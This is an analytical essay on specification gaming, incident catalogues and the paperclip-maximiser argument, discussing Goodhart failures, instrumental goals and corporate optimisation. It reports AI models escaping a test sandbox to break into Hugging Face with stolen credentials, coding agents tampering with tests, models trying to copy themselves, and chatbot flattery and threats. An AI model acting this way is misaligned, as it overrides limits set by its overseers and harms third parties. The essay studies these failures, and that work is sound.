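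Amodei and colleagues come closest to dealing with this. They treat side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities, or harms that fall on other people, and point out that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. But they are more optimistic about feedback loops in advertising. They argue that companies can catch the obvious ones in testing or replace them after bad results, losing revenue only temporarily. This is reasonable if the loop loses money, but a loop that makes money by showing people things they regret clicking on would produce good results by the company's own measure.

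The scheme covers only accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour, so it excludes any harm that a company knows about and accepts. A technical label such as "wrong concept" would be the same whether or not the company knew about the harm.

The omission is understandable because Pan and colleagues needed a true score to compare with each proxy, and in a simulation they could write one. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly assume a "regulator" with a known goal. In a real company, people want different things. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) covers companies more closely. It restates the four Goodhart variants but focuses on real cases and on how current business practices make the failures worse.

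A useful incident report would record the technical fault, the people harmed, the date the company found out and the effect on its income. Composer's broken calls wasted users' time and gave Cursor misleading data, so changing how Composer was scored was enough to fix the fault. When a fault harms outsiders but earns the company money, a regulator may have to change the company's incentives before anyone changes the metric.

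### What the catalogues can show

The best-known catalogue is a public list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started in April 2018 with 30 examples. An entry must fit the definition of specification gaming and be a clear hack, not merely a poor solution. Anyone can submit an example, and Krakovna decides whether it qualifies. The list had roughly doubled by April 2020, according to Krakovna and colleagues. A copy published under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, with entries up to 2023, has 69 examples.

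Only about four of those 69, or 6%, involve products released to the public, and the copy may contain no commercial case that passes the three-part test. Two of the four concern Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened one user and insisted to another that a past date was still to come. The list gives the chatbot's faulty objective as predicting the next word, but it isn't obvious that the threats exploited that objective. The third is Galactica, a language model from Meta that invented scientific papers. The fourth is the game *Elite Dangerous*, in which computer-controlled opponents used a bug to build extremely powerful weapons. Its entry gives the type of algorithm as unknown, so it isn't clear that anything was optimising.

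The evidence also varies in quality. Many entries cite research papers, but one about an image classifier is based on a Hacker News comment. An older copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes a robot vacuum that learned to drive backwards, and the original source for that entry is a tweet.

*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, is smaller and more careful, with 26 accounts of work by over 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the others come from interviews and publications, sometimes with further details from the people who did the work. This makes it a better source on how each failure happened. For example, researchers suggested that GPT-4 hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and they carried out the model's actions on the website. News stories presented the model as having hired someone spontaneously,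 but it only came up with the lie that it had a vision impairment.

Some of the 26 accounts describe successes, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, rather than failures. The collection concentrates on surprises during other research and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail people. It shares an author, Krakovna, with the earlier list, and six of the 12 accounts in its sections on flawed scores and exploited environments also appear among that list's 69 entries. Adding the two totals would count those cases twice.

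The AI Incident Database covers far more commercial systems. It is a public collection of more than a thousand events in which AI has harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly done so, and it draws heavily on news reports. Its entry criteria don't depend on how the harm came about, so a fraud that uses a faked video can qualify even though the software did what the fraudster wanted. Specification gaming that only wastes a few hours of a programmer's time is unlikely to reach the news. The database is therefore useful for finding possible cases, but someone has to investigate each one to find out whether the system's objective caused the problem.

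Neither these collections nor the complaints in Reward Hacking in the Wild can establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems ran without an incident or how many incidents went unreported. Suppose laboratories train 1,000 systems and companies run 10,000, and 5% of each game their objectives. If the laboratories publish 20 of their 50 cases and the companies publish two of their 500, laboratory examples will make up 91% of a complete catalogue of published cases, even though the two groups have the same failure rate and companies have ten times as many failures.

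Few of the entries in Krakovna's list are commercial products, but this is not evidence that commercial systems are safer. Growth in a catalogue is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect more failures, more systems or more people looking for examples.

The catalogues are much better evidence that the problem is general than of how often it occurs. Amodei and colleagues argue that the same causes, such as goals that a system can only partly observe, recur in very different settings, so bad objectives are not just individual designers' mistakes. The catalogues support this argument, since they record similar exploits in evolved circuits, video games and language models. To estimate a rate, researchers need to choose a sample of systems or sessions before they know which ones failed, and then examine all of them.

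## The paperclip maximiser: what it explains and what it does not

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine, far more capable than any person, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories, and people die because it has another use for the atoms in their bodies. Commentators often bring it up when a commercial system optimises the wrong thing. Parts of the thought experiment describe such systems well, but others depend on abilities that a route planner or a social media feed doesn't have.

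### Where the idea came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, seems to have made the earliest known public mention of the paperclip example in a message to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented a paper with the same example at a conference in Germany that summer. Bostrom probably wrote the paper months before the conference, so it is unclear from the dates who had the idea first.

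*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes how a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have an arbitrary sole goal, such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. In Bostrom's scenario, well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the example again, with an AI that managed production in a factory.

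In the factory version of the paperclip maximiser, people ask for paperclips and the machine takes the request too far. Yudkowsky thinks this version teaches the wrong lesson. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, explains that he had a different failure in mind, in which the developers would aim for some other goal but the AI's internal processes would settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to people. The "paperclips" would be tiny molecular shapes that happened to satisfy this goal, which is why the entry now calls them squiggles. *What’s wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's tweets from October 2022, quotes the complaint that the popular lesson is "false and not valuable".

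Researchers call a mistake in the stated goal an outer alignment failure, and a mismatch between the stated goal and the one the system learns an inner alignment failure. Specification gaming is normally an outer failure. Cursor stopped Composer's broken tool calls by changing how it scored them, but better scoring might not help with a system that had learned to pursue a different goal. The factory version of the paperclip maximiser is therefore the relevant one for most commercial cases, even if Yudkowsky intended something else. Bostrom's version, in which programmers make a mistake, is close to it. One contributor to the discussion defends the factory version on similar grounds, as a warning that a system which does exactly what people say needs extremely precise instructions.

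### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. A system's capability does not determine its goals.
2. The system's goal has no upper limit.
3. For almost any such goal, it helps to gain resources, keep running and keep the goal unchanged.
4. The system is capable enough to overcome people who try to stop it.

If all four are true, the machine will take resources that people need to live, even though it has nothing against them.

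Philosophers call the first premise the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* presents it as a claim about what is true in practice, not something that follows from the definition of a goal. The thesis rules out the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that paperclips aren't worth wanting. It implies that a paperclip maximiser is possible, but not that one is likely.

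For the second premise, Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the goal exactly. The machine's utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, so the trillionth paperclip is worth as much as the first. Most things people want have diminishing returns, as speed does for the delivery firm, so at some point people would rather have something else. The machine never reaches that point. It doesn't need to find the best possible plan, as long as it always chooses the action it expects to produce more paperclips.

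The third premise concerns instrumental goals, which are things a system pursues because they help with another goal. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day. It could stop work for 100 days to build a second production line, and make 2,000 a day after that. If it runs for *T* days in all, building the line is worthwhile when

2,000(*T* − 100) > 1,000*T*,

which is true whenever *T* is above 200. With no end date, building is always worthwhile, and so is building a third line. Switching the machine off on day 300 would cost it every paperclip it could have made afterwards, so it has a reason to prevent that. Giving it a new goal would cost it just as many.

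The same reasoning applies to goals other than making paperclips. Multicore and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. More computers would help with the proof, so the AI might turn all available matter into computers, even though its goal seems to have no effect on the physical world.

The fourth premise, that nobody can stop the machine, makes the outcome a catastrophe rather than a nuisance. Without it, someone would notice the second production line and unplug the machine. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rivals and be able to block any attempt to stop it.

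The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon question whether the first and fourth premises use "intelligence" in the same sense. A machine that can outwit all of humanity seems to need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reconsider one's goals. The orthogonality thesis is most plausible for a narrower kind of intelligence, skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. If the two premises rely on different kinds of intelligence, the argument is invalid. One possible reply, found in Bostrom's paper, is that a machine could be able to reconsider its goal but decline to change it, because it would judge the change by its current goal and expect fewer paperclips. That reply works if the machine has a single, clearly defined top goal. Bostrom doubted that people have one, and it is far from obvious that language models do.

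### King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice

Older stories contain some of these ideas. In Ovid's telling of the Greek myth, King Midas asks a god to turn everything he touches into gold. The god does exactly that, and Midas finds that he can't eat or drink. Bostrom's advice to be "careful about what we wish for" from a superintelligence is much the same warning. But Midas can ask the god to take the gift back, and the god agrees. OpenAI could similarly withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update.

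Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice is closer to the second premise. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath, and it keeps going after the bath is full because he has forgotten the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves fetch water. Hasty corrections can also backfire in software, as harsher penalties for bad code would have at Cursor.

The paperclip maximiser makes plans to gain resources and protect itself, unlike Midas's gold or the sorcerer's apprentice's broom. Most commercial software does not make such plans either, so Midas is a better comparison for a social media feed or a delivery deadline. The comparison is imperfect because Midas suffers from his own wish, whereas a company can get what it wants while the harm falls on other people.

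### What the thought experiment explains

The thought experiment is most useful for showing that a system can do harm without a bug or a bad motive, which people tend to look for when they see damage. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* applies this to financial software, arguing that the greater danger comes when the software works properly but maximises only short-term shareholder value. The healthcare algorithm also worked properly, in that it predicted spending as intended.

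The paperclip maximiser also explains why omissions from an objective matter more as a system becomes more capable. A weak optimiser can ignore human life and do no harm, because it can't find a plan that endangers anyone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result about omitted attributes, and the simulated cars that learned to block an on-ramp are a small example.

Giving an AI a worthier goal than making paperclips doesn't solve the problem. Multicore and colleagues describe an AI whose goal is to eliminate cancer, which it could do by vaporising everyone. In another of their examples, an AI maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness and reshapes people's faces into permanent smiles. A chat assistant's thumbs-up rating is a similar proxy, though the assistant can raise it only by changing what it writes.

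The paperclip story tends to obscure the fact that instrumental goals aren't always bad. *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, a collection of scenarios from writers on AI safety, includes an AI that plans the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its users might approve of a plan to rent computers for a broad search, but disapprove of a plan to build robotic laboratories that would speed up the experiments while badly damaging the environment. Both plans involve gaining resources, but they differ in what the AI takes and who is harmed, so a developer can't forbid all instrumental goals without making the system useless.

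### How well it fits the commercial cases

The table compares several cases with the paperclip argument. In each case, improving a score harmed something people cared about, but the argument also predicts that a system will gather resources and protect its goal.

| Case | Cost of the better score | Did the software seek extra resources or access? | Who kept the objective in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
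| Route planners | Traffic past people's homes | No | The company |
| Job advertising | Fewer women saw the advertisement | No | The platform |
| GPT-4o update | Flattery and poor advice | No | Nobody, since OpenAI withdrew it |
| Cursor's Composer | Broken tool calls, needless questions | No | Nobody, since Cursor changed the scoring |
| AI-run shops (simulated) | Lies and price-fixing | Only money, which was the objective | The testers |
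| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | A break-in at another company | Yes, internet access and stolen credentials | The testers |

Only the Hugging Face incident clearly fits the third premise. A route planner can't acquire more servers because it only chooses among paths on a map, and an advertising system only chooses among bids and audiences. These limits, much more than the quality of the programs' objectives, prevent the worst part of the paperclip story. That protection disappears if a company gives the same objective to an agent that can write code, spend money and send emails.

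In every row, people also chose the metric and could change it. A navigation company could add a term for the effect on residents tomorrow, and its route planner would not resist, though the company might well. The paperclip maximiser defends its own goal, whereas the defenders of a commercial metric are usually the managers, shareholders and customers who benefit from it.

A paperclip maximiser causes one enormous disaster with an obvious culprit, whereas commercial harms are often small and spread over many people. If a feed makes a billion people slightly angrier for one minute a day, that adds up to about 1,900 person-years of irritation every day. Nobody will report an accident, because each person loses only a minute a day. Someone watching for a paperclip-style catastrophe could easily miss this kind of harm.

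### Would a badly aligned machine be any good?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI risk researcher at Oxford, raised a more basic objection to the first premise in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview about Bostrom's case and others like it. His example is a robot that cleans houses. A simple reward for minimising dust won't make the robot clean well. There isn't enough data for it to learn by imitating people, and training it on human judgements probably doesn't work well enough either.

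Garfinkel finds it more natural to conclude that nobody will have highly capable cleaning robots until someone works out how to specify what they should do than to conclude that companies will build powerful and destructive dust-minimisers. A robot that throws out the sofa because sofas collect dust is a bad cleaner, and few people would buy one.

This objection could succeed even if the orthogonality thesis is true. The thesis is about which combinations of capability and goal are possible, while Garfinkel asks which ones engineers are likely to produce. Engineers develop a machine's capabilities and goals together. The training that teaches a robot to clean also shapes what it tries to do, so a serious fault in its goal tends to show up as poor cleaning.

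The commercial cases support Garfinkel's objection when the buyer sees the fault and is harmed by it. A battery owner whose trading software wears out the battery in a year will eventually want different software. The objection is weaker when the fault is hidden or harms somebody else. Suppose a robot removes 95% of the dust in a house but uses a cleaning fluid that ruins the floor after three years. Early reviews will be excellent, and the company may sell thousands of robots before anyone complains. The healthcare algorithm sold well despite its faulty label. Coding agents are also popular and useful, though some still tamper with tests.

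Defenders of the classic argument also reply that its premises are true but incomplete. The argument needs a further assumption about the speed of progress to show that catastrophe would follow. If each new robot is only a little more capable than the last, its makers can find and fix faults as they go. Bostrom thought the final step to superintelligence might take days rather than years, which would leave no time for this. Garfinkel answered that if progress is unlikely to come in one sudden jump, the classic argument contains a false premise, not just a missing one.

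Garfinkel's argument is stronger for ordinary products, since companies have so far been able to test, patch and withdraw them. But these fixes depend on someone noticing the fault. Gradual progress gives a company more chances to examine its metric, but the company can still miss the fault every time if the metric keeps going up.

### Goals with limits

Another way to avoid the paperclip problem is to drop the second premise and give the machine a goal it can finish. Researchers call such goals narrowly scoped. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of a machine that has to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Taking over the world's resources would only delay the milk.

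Bostrom had identified a problem with this kind of limit in *Superintelligence*. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had done so, because it might have miscounted or its memory might be wrong. With no other goal, it would use whatever resources it could find to check again.

Suppose the machine values success at 1, has a 1% doubt about its paperclip count, and halves the remaining doubt with each recount. The first recount is worth 0.005, the second 0.0025, and so on. The value never reaches zero, so a machine with no other goals never stops recounting. If each recount also loses the machine 0.00001 of value on another goal, it stops after nine. Even a very small competing goal is enough, which may be one reason people don't keep rechecking their work forever.

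The machine that delivers milk has the same problem. After delivering the milk, it might turn the planet into computers to make sure that it had. A deadline is safer. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the machine does after that can affect whether it succeeds. A deadline also removes the reason to expand in the earlier example, because a machine that stops after 150 days makes 150,000 paperclips with one production line, but only 100,000 if it pauses to build a second.

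A goal that repeats, such as making ten million paperclips every year, might also be fairly safe. Seizing the world's resources to recount this year's paperclips could provoke people to fight back, which would endanger next year's. This defence is weaker because it works only if the machine expects to lose something by provoking people, and a sufficiently powerful machine might not.

Much commercial software already has narrowly scoped goals. A route planner's task ends when it returns a route, and the cooling controller that DeepMind and Google tested looked only 15 minutes ahead. Engineers probably chose these limits to make the problem easier to solve, but the limits also remove most of the incentive to gather resources.

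Narrow goals and short time horizons don't protect anything the goal leaves out. A rider with ten minutes to deliver milk can still run a red light, as delivery riders in China did. A short horizon can add to the damage when the harm appears later, as with battery wear. A company that wants to prevent specification gaming therefore needs more than a narrow goal, although a narrow goal is a sensible precaution for an agent that can spend money or use the internet.

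### Corporations as paperclip maximisers

In the commercial cases, companies themselves often gathered resources and defended the metric. Some writers have concluded that the company is the real paperclip maximiser.

In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as very old, very slow AIs. They are artificial persons in law, they have goals, and they can replace any employee, including the chief executive. Stross distinguished a corporation's overt goal, such as making electric cars or selling insurance, from an implicit goal that all corporations share, which is to generate revenue. A corporation that fails to generate revenue goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one.

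Corporations usually make money by pursuing their overt goal, but Stross argues that they sometimes change their surroundings so that money reaches them anyway. Cars need roads, petrol stations and laws against jaywalking, so car companies pay lobbyists to get favourable rules. Those rules help cities spread out in ways that suit cars and hurt buses and trams. Stross calls the car, oil, road-building and insurance industries together a "paperclip-maximizing ecosystem", which kills about 1.25 million people a year.

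Ted Chiang, also a science-fiction writer, made a related argument in the same month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He started from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself until it covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks that technology executives imagine such a machine because it behaves as their own companies do, pursuing one goal and ignoring the damage. People can often recognise that they have gone too far when a friend tells them so. Chiang calls this ability insight and thinks these companies lack it. New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) includes extracts from the essay.

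Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He accepts much of the comparison, agreeing that corporations and future AIs are both non-human optimisers that can know what people value without acting on it. For instance, Facebook's employees know that people enjoy time with friends away from a screen, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge.

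Alexander rejects the inference that worries about AI are therefore misplaced. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in some ways, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion power plants and that engineers will never build one. The argument about executives' psychology is also historically wrong, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the idea before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

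Alexander is right about the inference. But several readers commented that Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism and used AI to introduce it, and Alexander's reply does little to answer what Chiang says about capitalism. A company can be dangerous in roughly the way Chiang describes whether or not a superintelligence ever exists.

The corporate reading explains why a bad metric can survive for years after everyone knows about it, which the original thought experiment leaves out. It fits the navigation apps and the social media feeds quite well. It also accounts for lobbying, a real example of an optimiser changing the rules it operates under. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) shows that the comparison still appeals to people who write about AI.

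The paperclip maximiser is less accurate about how companies work internally. Bostrom's 2003 paper excludes corporations from superintelligence because they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect and do worse than individual people at many things. Their parts also disagree, as when a Facebook employee warned about the new ranking points, whereas a paperclip maximiser has no employees to object. A company can ignore its staff, but regulators, courts and customers can make it change its goals, which is much harder to do to a machine that satisfies the fourth premise.

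### Whether AI systems pursue goals consistently

A paperclip maximiser always acts to further its goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, February 2026), a study from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, tested whether the mistakes of current AI models show the same consistency.

They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes:

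error = bias² + variance.

They then defined incoherence as variance divided by error. Suppose two agents have to set a thermostat to 20°C. The first always sets it to 23, so its squared error is 9, all from bias, and its incoherence is 0. The second sets it to 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Its average setting is correct and its squared error is also 9, but all of that comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. The researchers call an agent like the second a "hot mess", whereas a paperclip maximiser should resemble the first.

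The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, coding and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Increasing a model's size made its errors more consistent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks it made no difference or made them less consistent.

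The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser by predicting each step it would take towards a target. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a hidden goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

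Critics responded quickly. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, and that the paper and its publicity blur the two. The difference matters in the thermostat example, where the agent that always chooses 23 might have a faulty thermometer rather than a goal. An agent that wanted to cheat could also use a different trick each time and get different results, which would count as incoherent even though its aim never changed. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion even if one accepts the definition.

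Also, because incoherence is variance's share of total error, it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 10 to 1 and variance falls from 10 to 5, total error drops by 70%, but incoherence rises from 50% to 83%. Hägele and colleagues say they are studying what the errors consist of, not how often they occur. Their method also needs tasks with a known right answer, which limits what they can say about hidden or open-ended goals.

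The study is reasonable evidence against assuming that a more capable model will automatically pursue one goal more consistently, but it gives no reassurance about specification gaming. If training rewards the wrong thing, the result is bias, and the researchers say their findings make that problem relatively more important. The models tested are also old, and newer ones can work on long tasks that those models could not have completed.

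*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) looked for instrumental goals more directly. It compared language models trained mainly by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback, and reported cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. The third premise predicts this kind of behaviour. But a test written to reveal instrumental goals can also suggest them, and planning to make a copy is much easier than keeping one running. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* distinguishes between models that may use blackmail or sabotage as a means to some other objective and models that have a stable objective of undermining human control. Nobody has yet proved that models can develop such a stable objective, as opposed to undermining control when circumstances encourage it.

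### Two explanations of the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the commercial case that looks most like the thought experiment. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models found a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the internet, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems.

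In *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer* (2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler takes the comparison literally. He says that OpenAI had told the model to solve the benchmark "at any cost", and it did what it was told. A person would understand that "pass the test" rules out breaking into anyone's computers, but according to Miessler this unstated limit was not clear to the AI. If so, the remedy would be to make AI systems better at working out what people mean, including limits on how they may carry out a task.

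In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) attributes these behaviours to how the models are trained. AI companies use reinforcement learning to push models towards high scores on imperfect measures, such as user approval, task completion and benchmark results. They also keep retraining the whole model for particular tasks instead of building a separate system for each. Acemoglu suspects that each round adds a skill but may distort the model's behaviour elsewhere, and he calls the result "distorted intelligence". He acknowledges that the models are too complex for anyone to be sure.

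Acemoglu quotes one of the agents' reasoning logs, which counts strongly against part of Miessler's account. The agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same. That agent, at least, understood the limit, as o3 seems to have done when it cheated in METR's tests. Training therefore has to make the model both work out what people want and act on it.

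Miessler is still right that the incident has the main elements of the paperclip story on a small scale. The model had a narrow goal and gained access and credentials because they helped it reach that goal. It also took a long series of steps towards it, which doesn't look much like a hot mess. But there is no sign that the model sought internet access for any purpose beyond the test, or that it tried to protect its goal from OpenAI. Miessler describes the outcome as fairly benign and notes that nobody knows whether the model would have held back from something more dangerous.

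Acemoglu's explanation covers more cases than the paperclip maximiser does, including flattery, overconfidence and cheating on tests, none of which involves gaining resources. The spread of the goblin habit supports the idea that training for one score can change behaviour elsewhere, as does the Anthropic experiment in which models that cheated on coding tasks went on to other misconduct. Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. That condition matters a great deal, since OpenAI believed its test environment was isolated.

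Miessler and Acemoglu also differ about whose intentions matter. Miessler asks whether the AI followed the wishes of the person who gave it the task. Acemoglu asks whose objectives an AI should serve, since the objectives of AI executives differ from those of American workers or people in poorer countries. A model could follow every unstated wish of its owner and still do damage that Acemoglu would want to prevent, just as a route planner can please every driver who uses it and still harm other people.

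Acemoglu recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to a clearly defined field such as legal work. Confinement would probably help, because a model that can only read and draft contracts has fewer ways to cause harm and fewer other tasks in which a fault learned on one task could appear. The advice on metrics is harder to follow, because a simple metric is easier to check but usually leaves more out. For example, a legal model judged on the number of contracts it finishes could learn to stop reading them carefully.
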